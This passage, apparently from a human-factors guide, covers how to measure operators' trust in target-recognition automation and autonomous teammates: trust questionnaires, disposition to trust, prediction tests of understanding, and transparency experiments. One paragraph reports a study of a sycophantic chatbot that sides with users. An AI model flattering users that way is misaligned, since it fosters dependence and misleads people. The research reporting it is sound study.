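TOAST's designers also wanted to avoid wording that treats machines as people, according to a lecture abstract in the *Proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society 2019 Annual Meeting* (2019). Earlier questionnaires attributed intentions to fairly simple decision processes, which annoyed operators and led to poor data. For example, a crew member may not know how to answer when asked whether box-drawing software is underhanded.

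That question comes from the most widely used trust questionnaire, by Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and colleagues. It goes by several names, including the Trust in Automation Scale and the Trust in Automated Systems Survey. Calling it "the Jian scale" avoids confusion with Körber's questionnaire. Respondents rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as that the system is deceptive or that the respondent is wary of it. The other seven are favourable, such as that the system is dependable, that it has integrity or that the respondent can trust it.

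In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) built the scale from single words. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English sorted 138 words by their relation to trust and suggested others. Then 120 people rated how closely 96 words were related to trust or to distrust. Some thought about trust in machines, some about trust in other people, and some about trust in general. Another 30 people judged how similar 30 of the words were, one pair at a time. The researchers grouped the words by similarity and wrote a statement for each group. For instance, "sneaky" and "steal" became the statement about underhanded behaviour.

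This was an unusual way to develop a questionnaire, and nobody in these studies rated a system they had used. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database found that the scale's development met only six of their thirteen guidelines. The development process included no stated definition of trust, no explanation of how the words were turned into statements, and no test of reliability or validity.

The word ratings also led to a long dispute. When people rated words with machines in mind, a word's average trust rating correlated at −0.95 with its average distrust rating. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension. Testers who accept this conclusion reverse the scores of the five distrust answers, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and then add up all twelve.

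However, the correlation is between words, not people. It shows that a word close in meaning to trust, such as "loyalty", is far from distrust, but an operator who has high trust in a particular system does not necessarily have low distrust of it. To test this, researchers have to look at how people answer the questionnaire about a system.

Several teams have since done so, and their results favour two dimensions. *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2008 study by Spain and colleagues in which 60 students monitored a task with an automated aid. A model with two related factors, trust and distrust, fitted their answers best. Wright's team then analysed 503 completed questionnaires from six studies of people searching for targets with an autonomous agent, and found two factors that accounted for over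 71% of the variance. Leaving aside the statement about familiarity, the trust statements correlated with one another at 0.77 to 0.90, and the distrust statements at 0.54 to 0.76. The correlations between the two groups, with distrust scores reversed, were only 0.25 to 0.54.

People in those six studies filled in the questionnaire more than once, so Wright and colleagues also analysed only the first questionnaire from each of 91 participants. Two factors appeared again, but the correlations between the groups were higher, at 0.43 to 0.69. Trust and distrust may become more distinct as people gain experience with a system, but the difference could also come from one study that supplied 213 of the 503 questionnaires.

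Scharowski and colleagues ran the largest test, a preregistered experiment with 1,485 people. Participants watched interactions with a trustworthy or an untrustworthy AI, either an automated vehicle or a chatbot. A single-factor model fitted their ratings poorly, and only the model with separate trust and distrust factors fitted acceptably. The experiment is strong evidence about the scale because it was large and included untrustworthy systems, but participants only watched the AI and did not have to depend on it.

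There are also theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust. Scharowski and colleagues cite the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who argued that both are ways of coping with uncertainty. Trust lets a person take a risk by setting aside possible bad outcomes, while distrust makes the person focus on those outcomes and take precautions. A crew member might do both, relying on the system for most of the image while checking every patch of woodland.

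None of this proves that trust and distrust are separate states of mind. The Jian scale measures distrust only with unfavourable statements, which it puts first. People often respond differently to favourable and unfavourable wording, so their answers can form two factors even when they have a single underlying attitude. When asked about "the system" in general, people may also picture it clearly for one statement and only vaguely for another. If so, trust and distrust should separate less when testers ask about one condition at a time.

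It is safer for a tester to calculate separate scores for trust and distrust, and doing so loses nothing. Suppose one crew member averages 5.0 on the seven favourable statements and 4.0 on the distrust statements, and another averages 4.0 and 2.6. Both have the same overall score, about 4.6. The first is confident but wary and may respond well to advice on when to check the system. The second has little distrust of the system but isn't convinced by it, and may need to see more of its record.

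The statement "I am familiar with the system" fits neither group well. In the analysis by Wright and colleagues, the two factors explained less than half of the variation in answers to it. This is consistent with the original study, where "familiarity" stood apart from all the other words. Testers should also avoid treating the midpoint, 4, as neutral, because Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* that ratings on the original scale lean towards the positive end. A score of 5 is more informative when compared with the same operator's score in another condition.

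Two well-known trust scales, the Jian scale and the Chancey scale, can also measure different things. Human factors researchers pooled ratings from 129 undergraduates in four flight-simulator experiments, in which an imperfect alarm helped the students monitor gauges. They analysed answers to both scales together, separating differences between people from changes in each person's answers. The two scales were only weakly related. The Jian scale's trust factor predicted all three Chancey factors to a small or medium extent, but its distrust factor predicted none of them.

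Some of the conclusions depended on the scale used. In one of the four experiments, trust fell under heavier task load on the Chancey scale but not on the Jian scale. In another, students with three tasks instead of two gave higher ratings on the Jian scale but similar ratings on the Chancey scale. Anyone reporting that workload "lowered trust" should therefore name the questionnaire, and anyone comparing two tests should check that both used the same one.

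### Questionnaires for teams and weapons

All these scales were written for tools, and they may miss what matters about an autonomous teammate. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) addresses the concern that surveys developed for human teams or for automation do not capture what is specific to human-autonomy teams. A scale is sensitive if its scores change when trust changes. For example, a crew member who stops telling an autonomous teammate which areas they have searched might still agree that it performs consistently and helps them achieve their goals, so TOAST would miss the change in trust.

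Even a sensitive scale can miss a change in a small test. Suppose twelve operators complete TOAST for clear images and for hazy ones, and the differences between their two scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference extends about 0.76 points either side. The test would usually miss a real drop of half a point, so the tester shouldn't take the lack of a clear difference as evidence that trust stayed the same.

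The US Army has tried to write a questionnaire specifically for AI weapon systems. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue that general questions miss what is particular about trusting a weapon in battle. They also argue that researchers had validated existing scales mainly on civilians or on young military personnel with little operational experience. They collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, although the paper's online abstract gives the figure as "over 80". The events ranged from a table-top war game to live firing, and the systems included armed drones and four-legged robots.

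Experienced soldiers helped to write the questions, which compared the AI with a "battle buddy". The questions covered tasks such as staying concealed, providing covering fire, avoiding friendly casualties and carrying out kill orders without close supervision. A factor analysis used data from three of the events, which involved 67 soldiers. Three of the four factors made sense: whether the device followed the mission plan and worked, whether it was negligent or dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth did not, because it contained favourable questions about trust that loaded negatively.

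Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version may not be a clear measure of trust, partly because some questions are confusing or "double-barreled", meaning they ask about two things at once. An invented example is "The drone is accurate and safe near friendly troops", which a soldier cannot answer properly if the drone is accurate but dangerous. The Jian scale has the same fault in its item about being suspicious of the system's "intent, action, or output". The Army's questions are still useful for finding out what worries soldiers, but their total should not yet be used as a trust score.

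Lee, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems*, propose measuring responsivity as an alternative to existing trust scales. Responsivity is a machine's ability to go beyond its basic function and support the wider needs and expectations of the people it works with. They argue that existing scales suit an operator who supervises one machine in one setting, while trust in newer systems develops in both directions and across many settings. Respondents rate the machine on points such as whether it detects that its human partner has missed something, or adapts to that partner's habits. For each point, respondents also state how much the ability matters and how often the situation arises.

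In a survey by Lee and colleagues, respondents rated machines as more responsive when the task suited the machine. Lee and colleagues have also designed an experiment in which 110 people use a language model to search hundreds of news documents for a terrorist threat. One version of the model is highly responsive and the other is not. In pilot data, the responsive version got higher ratings, but there were signs that participants copied and pasted their responses.

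The experiment is meant to find out how responsivity relates to performance, trust and behaviour, so it is too early to use responsivity in place of trust. The ratings describe the machine, which puts them closer to perceived performance in the chain. An operator could rate a teammate as highly responsive and still rely on it too much. The approach is more promising for finding what a teammate does badly, because a low rating for noticing missed information gives designers something specific to fix.

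### Asking the questions

Testers can ask about one task and one condition at a time without rewording the questionnaire's statements. They put an instruction above the statements, such as "Answer for finding launchers through haze, as you did in the last run." The crew member then rates "The system performs consistently" for that task in haze, and the tester can compare the rating with the system's reliability in haze.

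Rewording the statements themselves is riskier. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify validated questionnaires, often by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Even small changes like this can affect how people judge a technology, and few researchers check the altered version. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examines altered versions of the Jian scale, warns that changing a scale's parts can easily undo its validation. However, Lee and colleagues found that fitting their definitions to the machine and task made the questions easier to interpret. A tester who needs specific questions can add them after the validated scale and score them separately. The test report should print the instructions and every statement, as *It makes you think* (2025), a study of AI assistance in office work, does for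 the Jian scale.

The timing of the questions matters as much as their wording. In the Army's force-on-force exercise, soldiers completed questionnaires before training on a drone, after training, after platoon missions and after company missions. That schedule can separate the effect of training from the effect of use. Scores from before training need care because they record only expectations. For example, crew members cannot sensibly rate their comfort with information "that the system provided" until they have received some.

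Repeated questionnaires can soon ask too much of participants. Giving the nine-item TOAST for two tasks, in two conditions, at four moments requires 144 answers per person. Razin and Alexander warn that too many questions tire people and lower the quality of the data, whether they come in one long survey or many short ones. They suggest short surveys during a task and longer ones before and after it or between missions. Researchers have validated a three-item version of the Jian scale for frequent use, so a tester could use that between runs and keep TOAST for the start and end of each day.

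Some people will answer carelessly. Wright and colleagues removed questionnaires with the same answer to all twelve statements on the Jian scale, those with contradictory answers, and those finished in under six seconds. These and other exclusions, such as incomplete forms, reduced 604 questionnaires to 503. The contradiction check works because the Jian scale mixes favourable and unfavourable statements. TOAST's statements are all favourable, so a row of sixes could be an honest opinion. A tester using it should therefore record how long each person takes and ask a few of them to explain an answer aloud.

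## Accounting for the operator's disposition to trust

Two crew members can watch a target-recognition system make the same mistakes and still give it different trust scores, partly because they had different attitudes towards machines before the test. A tester who ignores this may conclude that the system caused attitudes the operators already had.

### What operators bring and how to measure it

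The most general dispositional factor is propensity to trust machines. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the closely related "machine heuristic", the tendency to see automation as safer and more trustworthy than people.

The perfect automation schema is a narrower belief about how well automation performs. Its two parts are high expectations and all-or-none thinking, which is the belief that a system either works perfectly or is useless. These can have opposite effects on the same crew member. High expectations may lead them to accept the first boxes readily, while all-or-none thinking may lead them to reject every box after the first one drawn around a farm truck.

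| What operators bring | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Propensity to trust machines | Six general statements, such as "Technology is reliable", rated for agreement |
| Perfect automation schema | Eight statements, with separate scores for high expectations and all-or-none thinking |
| Negative attitudes towards robots | Fourteen statements about interacting with robots, their social influence and emotional contact with them |
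| Personality | Standard questionnaires on traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness |
| Need for cognition (enjoyment of hard thinking) | Six statements, such as preferring complex problems to simple ones |
| Age and culture | Direct questions about age, nationality and upbringing |
| Expertise | Years in the job, a test of skill at the task, and a separate questionnaire on knowledge of AI |

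*Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust* lists culture, age, gender, personality and early experiences as sources of dispositional trust. Age and culture are easy to record but hard to interpret. For example, Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2017) compared young adults, military personnel and older adults in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?* Such groups differ in training and experience of technology as well as age, so a tester can't attribute a difference between them to age alone. *Remotely seeing is believing* notes that disposition can also shift with long-term experience, so a score recorded when an operator was recruited ten years ago may be out of date.

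On average, these factors have a modest relationship with trust. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites Hancock and colleagues' 2021 meta-analysis of 142 studies of trust in robots. Trust correlated at 0.22 with individual characteristics, including propensity to trust, at 0.27 with the operator's ability and at 0.60 with the robot's performance. Squaring these correlations shows that the three factors are associated with about 5%, 7% and 36% of the variation in trust. But the 0.22 figure pools many different traits, so a well-chosen measure may correlate more strongly with trust. Kaplan, Kessler and Brill analysed 65 articles on trust in AI and also found that characteristics of the person predict trust.

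Attitudes to AI in particular can be strongly associated with trust. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which people talked to a chatbot that either tended to side with them or did not. After controlling for personality and demographics, each additional unit on a measure of attitude to AI was associated with ratings 0.37 higher for trust in the chatbot's performance and 0.41 higher for moral trust. Making the chatbot sycophantic raised these ratings less, by 0.30 and 0.31.

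*Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), on the other hand, found no significant link between negative attitudes to robots and trust after people had worked with one. Need for cognition didn't predict trust either. Some of the correlations were as large as −0.33, but the statistics imply only about 24 participants, which is too few to distinguish a correlation of that size from zero.

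### How experience changes the weight of disposition

Merritt and Ilgen (2008), in *Not all trust is created equal*, separated the trust people start with from the trust they learn. In their study, 255 students searched X-ray images of luggage for weapons and could choose to use an automatic screener. The students rated the same six statements about trust before and after they had experience of the screener. The first ratings, which Merritt and Ilgen call dispositional trust, could reflect only disposition and whatever the students had heard. The later ratings, which they call history-based trust, also reflected how the screener had behaved. Because the statements were identical, different wording cannot explain why the two sets of ratings related differently to other measures.

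Students with different characteristics also perceived the same machine differently. These perceptions explained 52% of the variation in trust beyond what the machine's actual characteristics explained. That figure is probably somewhat inflated, because the students rated both their perceptions and their trust.

According to the summary in *Trusting Robocop*, dispositional trust and extraversion mattered most early on, before the students had much basis for judging the machine. This makes sense, because a crew member has only general beliefs about machines before seeing any boxes, but can judge the machine by its record after seeing 500.

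The effect of disposition does not always fade with use, though. In *Changes in Trust in Automation (TIA) after performing a visual search task*, people with a higher propensity to trust machines gave higher trust ratings on average, and this relationship was no weaker after they had used the system than before.

One reason may be that people learn slowly from feedback. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured 240 people's propensity to trust before giving them three tasks with a simulated AI assistant. Each extra point on the propensity scale added 8.4 percentage points to people's starting estimate of the assistant's accuracy. Participants saw the right answer after every trial, yet they changed their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, requires.

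Suppose two crew members differ by one point in propensity to trust, and so by 8.4 points in their starting estimates. Each gives the starting estimate as much weight as ten earlier boxes. After they both see the same ten boxes, Bayes' rule would halve the gap to 4.2 points. If they revise their estimates only half as far as the rule requires, the gap will still be 6.3 points. A one-day test could easily end before the gap has closed.

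The gap can also carry over to a new task. Biswas and colleagues found that people who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, although the assistant's accuracy ranged from 30% to 90% across the tasks. A tester who gives every operator the tasks in the same order therefore can't separate the effect of a task from the effect of what came before it.

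### Seeing the machine as a tool or a teammate

The influence of disposition also depends on what operators think the machine is doing. Human factors researchers gave 118 students a simulated robot partner that scouted a city ahead of a motorcade. At each of 24 scenes, the robot reported that the area was safe or threatening, and the students rated their confidence in its assessment and how likely they were to act on its recommendation. Half of the students received reports that cited physical evidence, such as traces of chemicals or a weapon-shaped X-ray image. The other half saw the same scenes but received reports that cited psychological evidence, such as agitated speech or signs of stress in people's faces.

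Before the mission, the students completed several questionnaires, including the Robot Threat Assessment. It describes 20 security scenarios, ten in which a robot makes a physical analysis and ten in which it makes a psychological one. For each scenario, respondents rate how much the robot is making a psychological judgement, how confident they are in its analysis and how likely they would be to act on it.

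Average trust hardly differed between the two groups, but pre-mission scores predicted trust during the mission much better in one group than in the other. The table shows some of the correlations.

| Score before the mission | Robot cites physical evidence | Robot cites psychological evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in robots' psychological judgements (Robot Threat Assessment) | −0.10 | 0.42 |
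| Confidence in robots' physical judgements (Robot Threat Assessment) | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Intention to rely on a robot partner | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| All-or-none thinking about automation | −0.41 | −0.14 |

The researchers explain this by the students' mental models. In their account, attitudes to robot partners matter little when the robot reads instruments, because it looks like an advanced tool, but they do matter when it judges people's intentions, because it then looks more like a teammate. All-or-none thinking seems to matter more when the robot looks like a tool, perhaps because people expect a tool to be perfect, but that difference between the groups could be due to chance.

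The second row of the table fits the explanation badly, because confidence in robots' physical judgements should have predicted trust in the robot that made them, and it didn't. A simpler reading is that general confidence in robots matters most when a robot does something people don't expect of a machine. The students also never learned whether the robot was right, so they couldn't base their trust on its track record. The correlations between disposition and trust would probably be weaker in a test with feedback.

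This robot was a tool for both groups by the tests of Porter and colleagues, because it never adjusted to its partner. Only the description of its reasoning differed. The wording of a briefing can therefore change how much an operator's disposition to trust matters, even for the same system. Crew members who are told that the software matches outlines may differ less from one another in their trust than those who are told that it works out what a driver intends. Testers should give every operator the same description, the one operators will get in the field.

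### Where disposition predicts trust but not behaviour

*Trusting Robocop* cites research in which propensity to trust was related to every step from beliefs to reliance. Other results are weaker, and *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) concludes that it is still uncertain how much this propensity affects behaviour.

The most useful evidence comes from professionals. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists rated 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant, saw an AI's rating and then revised their own. Reliance was measured as how far a doctor moved towards the AI's rating, as a share of the gap between the two initial ratings. Propensity to trust affected reliance only through trust in the system. Through that trust, each extra point of propensity on a five-point scale moved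 doctors 2.4 percentage points further towards the AI's rating (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 4.2). Since doctors moved only about 10% of the way on average, the effect is not trivial, but it would be hard to detect in a test with a dozen operators.

A higher propensity to trust made the doctors more likely to accept both good and bad advice. Each additional point of propensity, through its effect on trust, raised relative AI reliance by 2.5 percentage points and lowered relative self-reliance by 3.0. There was no sign that propensity helped the doctors tell good advice from bad.

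Neither liking technology nor need for cognition predicted trust or reliance. Doctors with more years of experience relied on the AI less, although they were only slightly more accurate on their own. Without the AI, those with more than five years' experience were right 64.1% of the time and the others 63.5%, while the AI was right in 19 of 24 cases (79%). Because years of experience can be a misleading measure of expertise, testers should also measure how well each operator does the task alone.

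The link between personality and behaviour is even less certain. Drzakowski (2005), in *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, gave 253 students a luggage-screening task much like Merritt and Ilgen's. Trust in the automatic screener affected use and monitoring, but extraversion and conscientiousness had no significant effect on either. Merritt and Ilgen, however, concluded that extraversion and propensity to trust machines can improve predictions of who will use automation.

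Some operator characteristics may affect behaviour without changing trust. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people who knew more about AI relied more on a conversational AI, with a standardised effect of 0.18, and there was no evidence that trust accounted for the difference. This result supports Alarcon and Capiola's proposal to add a direct effect of individual differences on behaviour. A tester who measures only propensity and trust could therefore miss an influence on reliance.

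### Building disposition into the test

Testers should measure disposition before any briefing, because a briefing can change the answers. The dermatologists seem to have answered the propensity questions after using the AI, alongside the questions about trust in it. A doctor who had just seen the AI do well might have agreed more readily that technology is reliable. That would make propensity look like a cause of trust when it was partly an effect. Asking about trust again between the briefing and first use shows what the briefing changed.

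The sample should cover the range of disposition to trust among the people who will use the system. Volunteers often don't cover that range, because people who like technology are more willing to volunteer. For example, if 12 of a unit's 40 crew members volunteered to try a target-recognition system, those 12 would probably like technology more than the other 28.

| Propensity to trust machines | Crew members in the unit | Volunteers | Average trust after the test (1 to 7) |
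|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Medium | 16 | 4 | 4.5 |
| High | 12 | 7 | 5.5 |

If all 40 took part, average trust would be (12 × 3.5 + 16 × 4.5 + 12 × 5.5)/40 = 4.5. Average trust among the 12 volunteers is (1 × 3.5 + 4 × 4.5 + 7 × 5.5)/12 = 5.0. The test therefore overestimates the unit's average trust by half a point, even though every volunteer answered honestly.

The tester could weight the three groups by their share of the unit, which brings the average back to 4.5. But the low group's score would still come from one person. If that person had answered 2.5, the weighted average would be 4.2. Choosing four people from each group gives a much more reliable estimate from the same number of operators.

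The link between propensity and trust is stronger in this example than research suggests. With a correlation of 0.22, volunteers whose propensity is one standard deviation above the unit's average would score 0.22 standard deviations too high on trust. If trust scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the bias is about a quarter of a point, which is still enough to matter when a tester compares the score with a fixed requirement.

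Analysts can also use propensity as a covariate, a variable held constant when comparing groups. Suppose trust averages 5.0 among operators of version A and 4.6 among operators of version B, but the first group scored 0.6 points higher on propensity. If each additional point of propensity goes with 0.5 more points of trust, disposition accounts for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of the difference, and the system accounts for only the remaining 0.1. A dozen operators are too few to estimate that 0.5 reliably, so in a small test, it is better for each operator to use both versions, with the order varied between operators. Each person's general tendency to give high or low ratings then largely cancels out.

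The paper on the robot-partner experiment suggests that units choosing operators might prefer people with moderate scores, to avoid strong tendencies towards too much or too little trust. The experiment did not measure behaviour, however, so it cannot show that such people would rely on a robot any better. Predictions about individuals are also rough. A model in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) put 70% of people in the correct category for how their trust would change over time.

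Screening out people who tend to trust automation could do harm. In *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), 225 people searched 200 X-ray images of luggage with an automated aid, and those who expected automation to be trustworthy adjusted their trust more when the aid's reliability changed. Before a unit selects operators by their disposition to trust, it should have people with low, medium and high scores work with the system, and check whether the scores predict who accepts its correct boxes and who catches its errors.

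## Checking how well operators understand the system

Crew members with the same general attitude to machines can have different ideas about how a target-recognition system works. TOAST's four understanding statements measure only perceived understanding, which can differ from actual understanding, or how accurate operators' beliefs about the system are. A crew member who feels sure that the system has trouble with farm trucks, when its real weakness is camouflage nets, would get a high understanding score but double-check the wrong images.

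Researchers have found the same problem with situation awareness, which means knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments in which people saw more or less of an automated system's workings. In one experiment, showing more of the workings improved people's answers to factual questions about the situation but not their ratings of their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that such ratings may reflect people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

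### Asking operators to predict the system

A direct way to test how well operators actually understand the system is to ask them to predict what it will do. The tester runs a set of new images through the software and hides the results. The operator then looks at each unmarked image and predicts whether the system will draw a box, where the box will be, and whether the system will be right.

The tester should tell the crew member what is in each image. Someone who overlooks a launcher cannot predict that the system will miss it, and the test would wrongly count this as poor understanding of the system. The set of images should include several examples of each known kind of failure. It should also include images that look difficult but that the system handles well, because otherwise a crew member could score highly by predicting failure for every murky image. The tester should hold back the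 results until the end, since feedback would teach the crew member about the system during the test.

Suppose two crew members each make predictions for 40 images. The system is right on 28 of them and wrong on 12.

| | Crew member A | Crew member B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of own understanding (1 to 7) | 6.25 | 4.0 |
| Failures they predicted | 2 of 12 (17%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Successes they wrongly expected to be failures | 4 of 28 (14%) | 4 of 28 (14%) |
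| Correct predictions overall | 26 of 40 (65%) | 33 of 40 (82.5%) |

Crew member A is more confident than B but predicts less accurately than someone who knows nothing about the system and always answers "it will be right". That answer would be correct 28 times, or 70%. With a system that is right 95% of the time, it would score 95%, so the overall percentage alone is a poor measure of understanding. Comparing the first two kinds of prediction is better. A expects failure almost as often when the system succeeds as when it fails, while B can mostly predict which will happen.

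Twelve failures are enough to show a difference between A and B but not to rank a whole crew. The 95% confidence interval for the share of failures predicted is about 5% to 45% for A and 47% to 91% for B. A third crew member who predicted seven failures might understand the system as well as B.

The individual answers also show what A got wrong. If all four of A's false predictions concern farm trucks, and most of the failures A missed involve nets, A needs to learn about nets. Another general briefing might only raise the 6.25.

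Testers need to measure perceived understanding because it feeds trust in the chain, and so helps explain why A trusts the system. They also need to measure actual understanding, which helps explain whether A will trust the system in the right situations.

An autonomous teammate is harder to test this way because its behaviour depends on what the operator does. The tester can pause a simulation, hide the screen and ask the operator where the teammate will point its camera next if they keep searching the road, and where it will point if they switch to the woods. The tester then runs the simulation both ways from the same moment. If the teammate behaves differently in the two runs but the operator gave the same answer to both questions, they haven't understood that it adapts to them.

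### Understanding and trust among railway signallers

Some British railway signallers have to predict what automation will do as part of their daily work. Automated Route Setting (ARS) sets the routes for timetabled trains and decides which goes first when trains are late. It does not show which route it will set next. Signallers who expect a bad decision have to step in before ARS makes it, by setting the route themselves or switching ARS off for a section of track.

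Human factors researchers observed 21 signallers at eight workstations in four signalling centres. All were men with at least five years' experience of ARS. An observer sat with each signaller for 90 minutes in the late afternoon and recorded every five seconds whether he was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated to signalling ("quiet time"). Three signallers were observed twice because they were on duty again, making 24 observations.

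The signallers also rated 19 statements on a five-point scale. One was "I trust ARS". The rest covered nine factors that earlier research had linked to trust: reliability, robustness, understandability, competence, feedback, dependability, personal attachment, predictability and faith (confidence that ARS will cope with situations it may not have met before).

Signallers at the same workstation dealt with nearly identical traffic, yet their behaviour varied widely. Across all observations, signallers spent 1% to 19% of their time intervening and 4% to 66% in quiet time. The researchers classed each signaller as low, medium or high on each activity relative to others at the same workstation. They then compared the ratings of the low and high groups, using 19 signallers after excluding repeat visits and two disrupted sessions.

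The signallers who intervened least reported more trust in ARS and agreed more strongly that they understood how it works and why it makes its decisions. Ratings also differed between the groups on individual statements about feedback, predictability, reliability and faith, but not on any of the three statements about competence. Signallers with the most quiet time found it easier to understand what ARS does and had more confidence in decisions they were unsure about. Ratings did not differ between those who monitored a lot and those who monitored little.

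Understanding therefore accounted for three of the nine differences, more than any other factor. The researchers suggest that competence matters less in real safety-critical work than in the laboratory because the systems are already reliable and the operators are well trained. A simpler explanation may be that the signallers held similar views of ARS's competence. They all agreed that it performs well in normal running, and they thought it performed poorly during disruption. A shared belief can't explain why some signallers intervene more than others, even if it is the main reason they all use the system.

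The result is also less certain than it appears. Comparing 19 statements with three activities gives 57 comparisons, of which about three would reach the 5% significance threshold by chance. The main comparison was between groups of eight and five signallers. One signaller intervened far more on one of the two days he was observed than on the other, although he was at the same workstation and trains were running smoothly both times.

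Nobody checked whether the signallers' understanding was correct, or whether their interventions reduced delays. The study is reasonable evidence that operators who feel they understand a system tend to leave it alone. To find out whether they should, a tester could replay an afternoon's traffic, stop before each junction and ask the signallers which train ARS will send first.

### Three levels of transparency

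Designers often try to improve operators' understanding by making the system more transparent. A common guide is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It builds on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen. The table applies the model to an invented teammate that chooses where to point its camera.

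| Level | What the system shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and planned actions | "Searching the tree line for launchers" |
| 2 | The reasons for its choice, including what helps or limits it | "You are covering the road, and the trees offer better cover" |
| 3 | The results it expects, and how uncertain they are | "Finished in four minutes; may miss launchers under nets" |

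The levels are cumulative, so a level 3 display also includes goals and reasons. Level 3 comes closest to giving the operator the answers to a prediction test. But the model covers only what the display shows, which operators may not read, understand or believe. It also leaves out other ways of building understanding, such as involving operators in an agent's planning.

Eight of the 17 experiments van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed used the SAT model. An earlier review they describe found that researchers interpreted the model's levels differently, so two "level 2" displays may have little in common. A test report should therefore include a picture of each display instead of just giving its level.

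Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, tested the model with 45 students. The students watched a simulated unmanned ground vehicle cross a map with a squad of soldiers. One group of 15 saw only icons for the state of the vehicle's battery, mechanical parts, communications and perception. The second group also saw zones that would help or hinder the vehicle, such as rough ground or areas at risk of shelling. The third group saw all of this plus the vehicle's expected state at the end of the route and markings for uncertain information. During six scenarios, the students repeatedly answered questions about what was happening.

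| Measure | Status only | Status and reasons | Status, reasons and projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust before and after (maximum 77) | 54.6, then 52.7 | 57.2, then 60.7 | 61.5, then 60.1 |
| Correct answers to why resources had fallen | 31% | 86% | 79% |
| Correct answers to four questions that every display could answer | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 38.1 | 37.2 | 41.4 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 66.5 | 78.4 | 70.4 |

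Trust rose only in the group that saw reasons without projections. The change in trust differed between groups slightly more than chance would usually produce (p = 0.045), but follow-up comparisons found no clear difference between any two groups. A second trust questionnaire showed a similar pattern, but its differences could easily be due to chance. The differences in workload and usability could also be due to chance.

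Scores for explaining the vehicle's losses rose from 31% to 86%, but the first group's display didn't contain the answer. The three groups did about equally well on the questions they could all answer from their displays, and the projections didn't measurably improve comprehension. When Boyce and colleagues asked which parts of the display had been useful, 12 of the 15 students in the third group named the current status icons, and none named the projected ones.

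Boyce and colleagues say the experiment is best treated as a pilot because the groups were so small. It also tested comprehension of the display more than understanding of the vehicle, since the students never had to predict what the vehicle would do next. Nor did they have to decide whether to rely on the vehicle, so the experiment cannot show whether their trust was well calibrated.

### Evidence for and against transparency

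Reviews report mostly favourable effects of transparency. Van de Merwe and colleagues found a general trend towards better situation awareness and performance, and only two of the 17 experiments they reviewed recorded higher workload. However, 12 of the 17 used people with no expertise in the task. A 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, but also made people depend on automation more.

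Some experiments with professionals support the reviews. In one, 34 ship navigators interpreted information from an automatic collision-avoidance system. More transparency improved their situation awareness without adding to their workload.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found more mixed results in three experiments with licensed crews in a nuclear control room simulator. The first two concerned automation of individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and safety interlocks. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, crews with the transparent displays responded faster to problems, noticed more deviations and found the work less complex. In the second experiment, crews rated their own awareness higher when spoken messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

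In the third experiment, an automated agent carried out whole procedures, and separate screens showed its past and current activities. The benefits disappeared, and crews with the extra screens noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked plant information less. Skraaning and Jamieson warn against assuming that transparency helps with agent-like automation, the kind closest to an autonomous teammate. But the third experiment changed both the type of automation and the position of the information. In the first experiments, the information appeared mostly beside the components it described, while in the third it was on separate screens that may have drawn attention away from the plant.

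*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 24 US Army aviators handled several simulated flight tasks at once while automation took over some of the work. Transparency displays, which showed the automation's state and reasoning, increased workload and reduced comprehension. They did not clearly raise trust, which the researchers measured partly with TOAST. Letting the aviators decide when to hand over a task did more for trust and comprehension than the displays did. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing explanations only on request or at selected moments.

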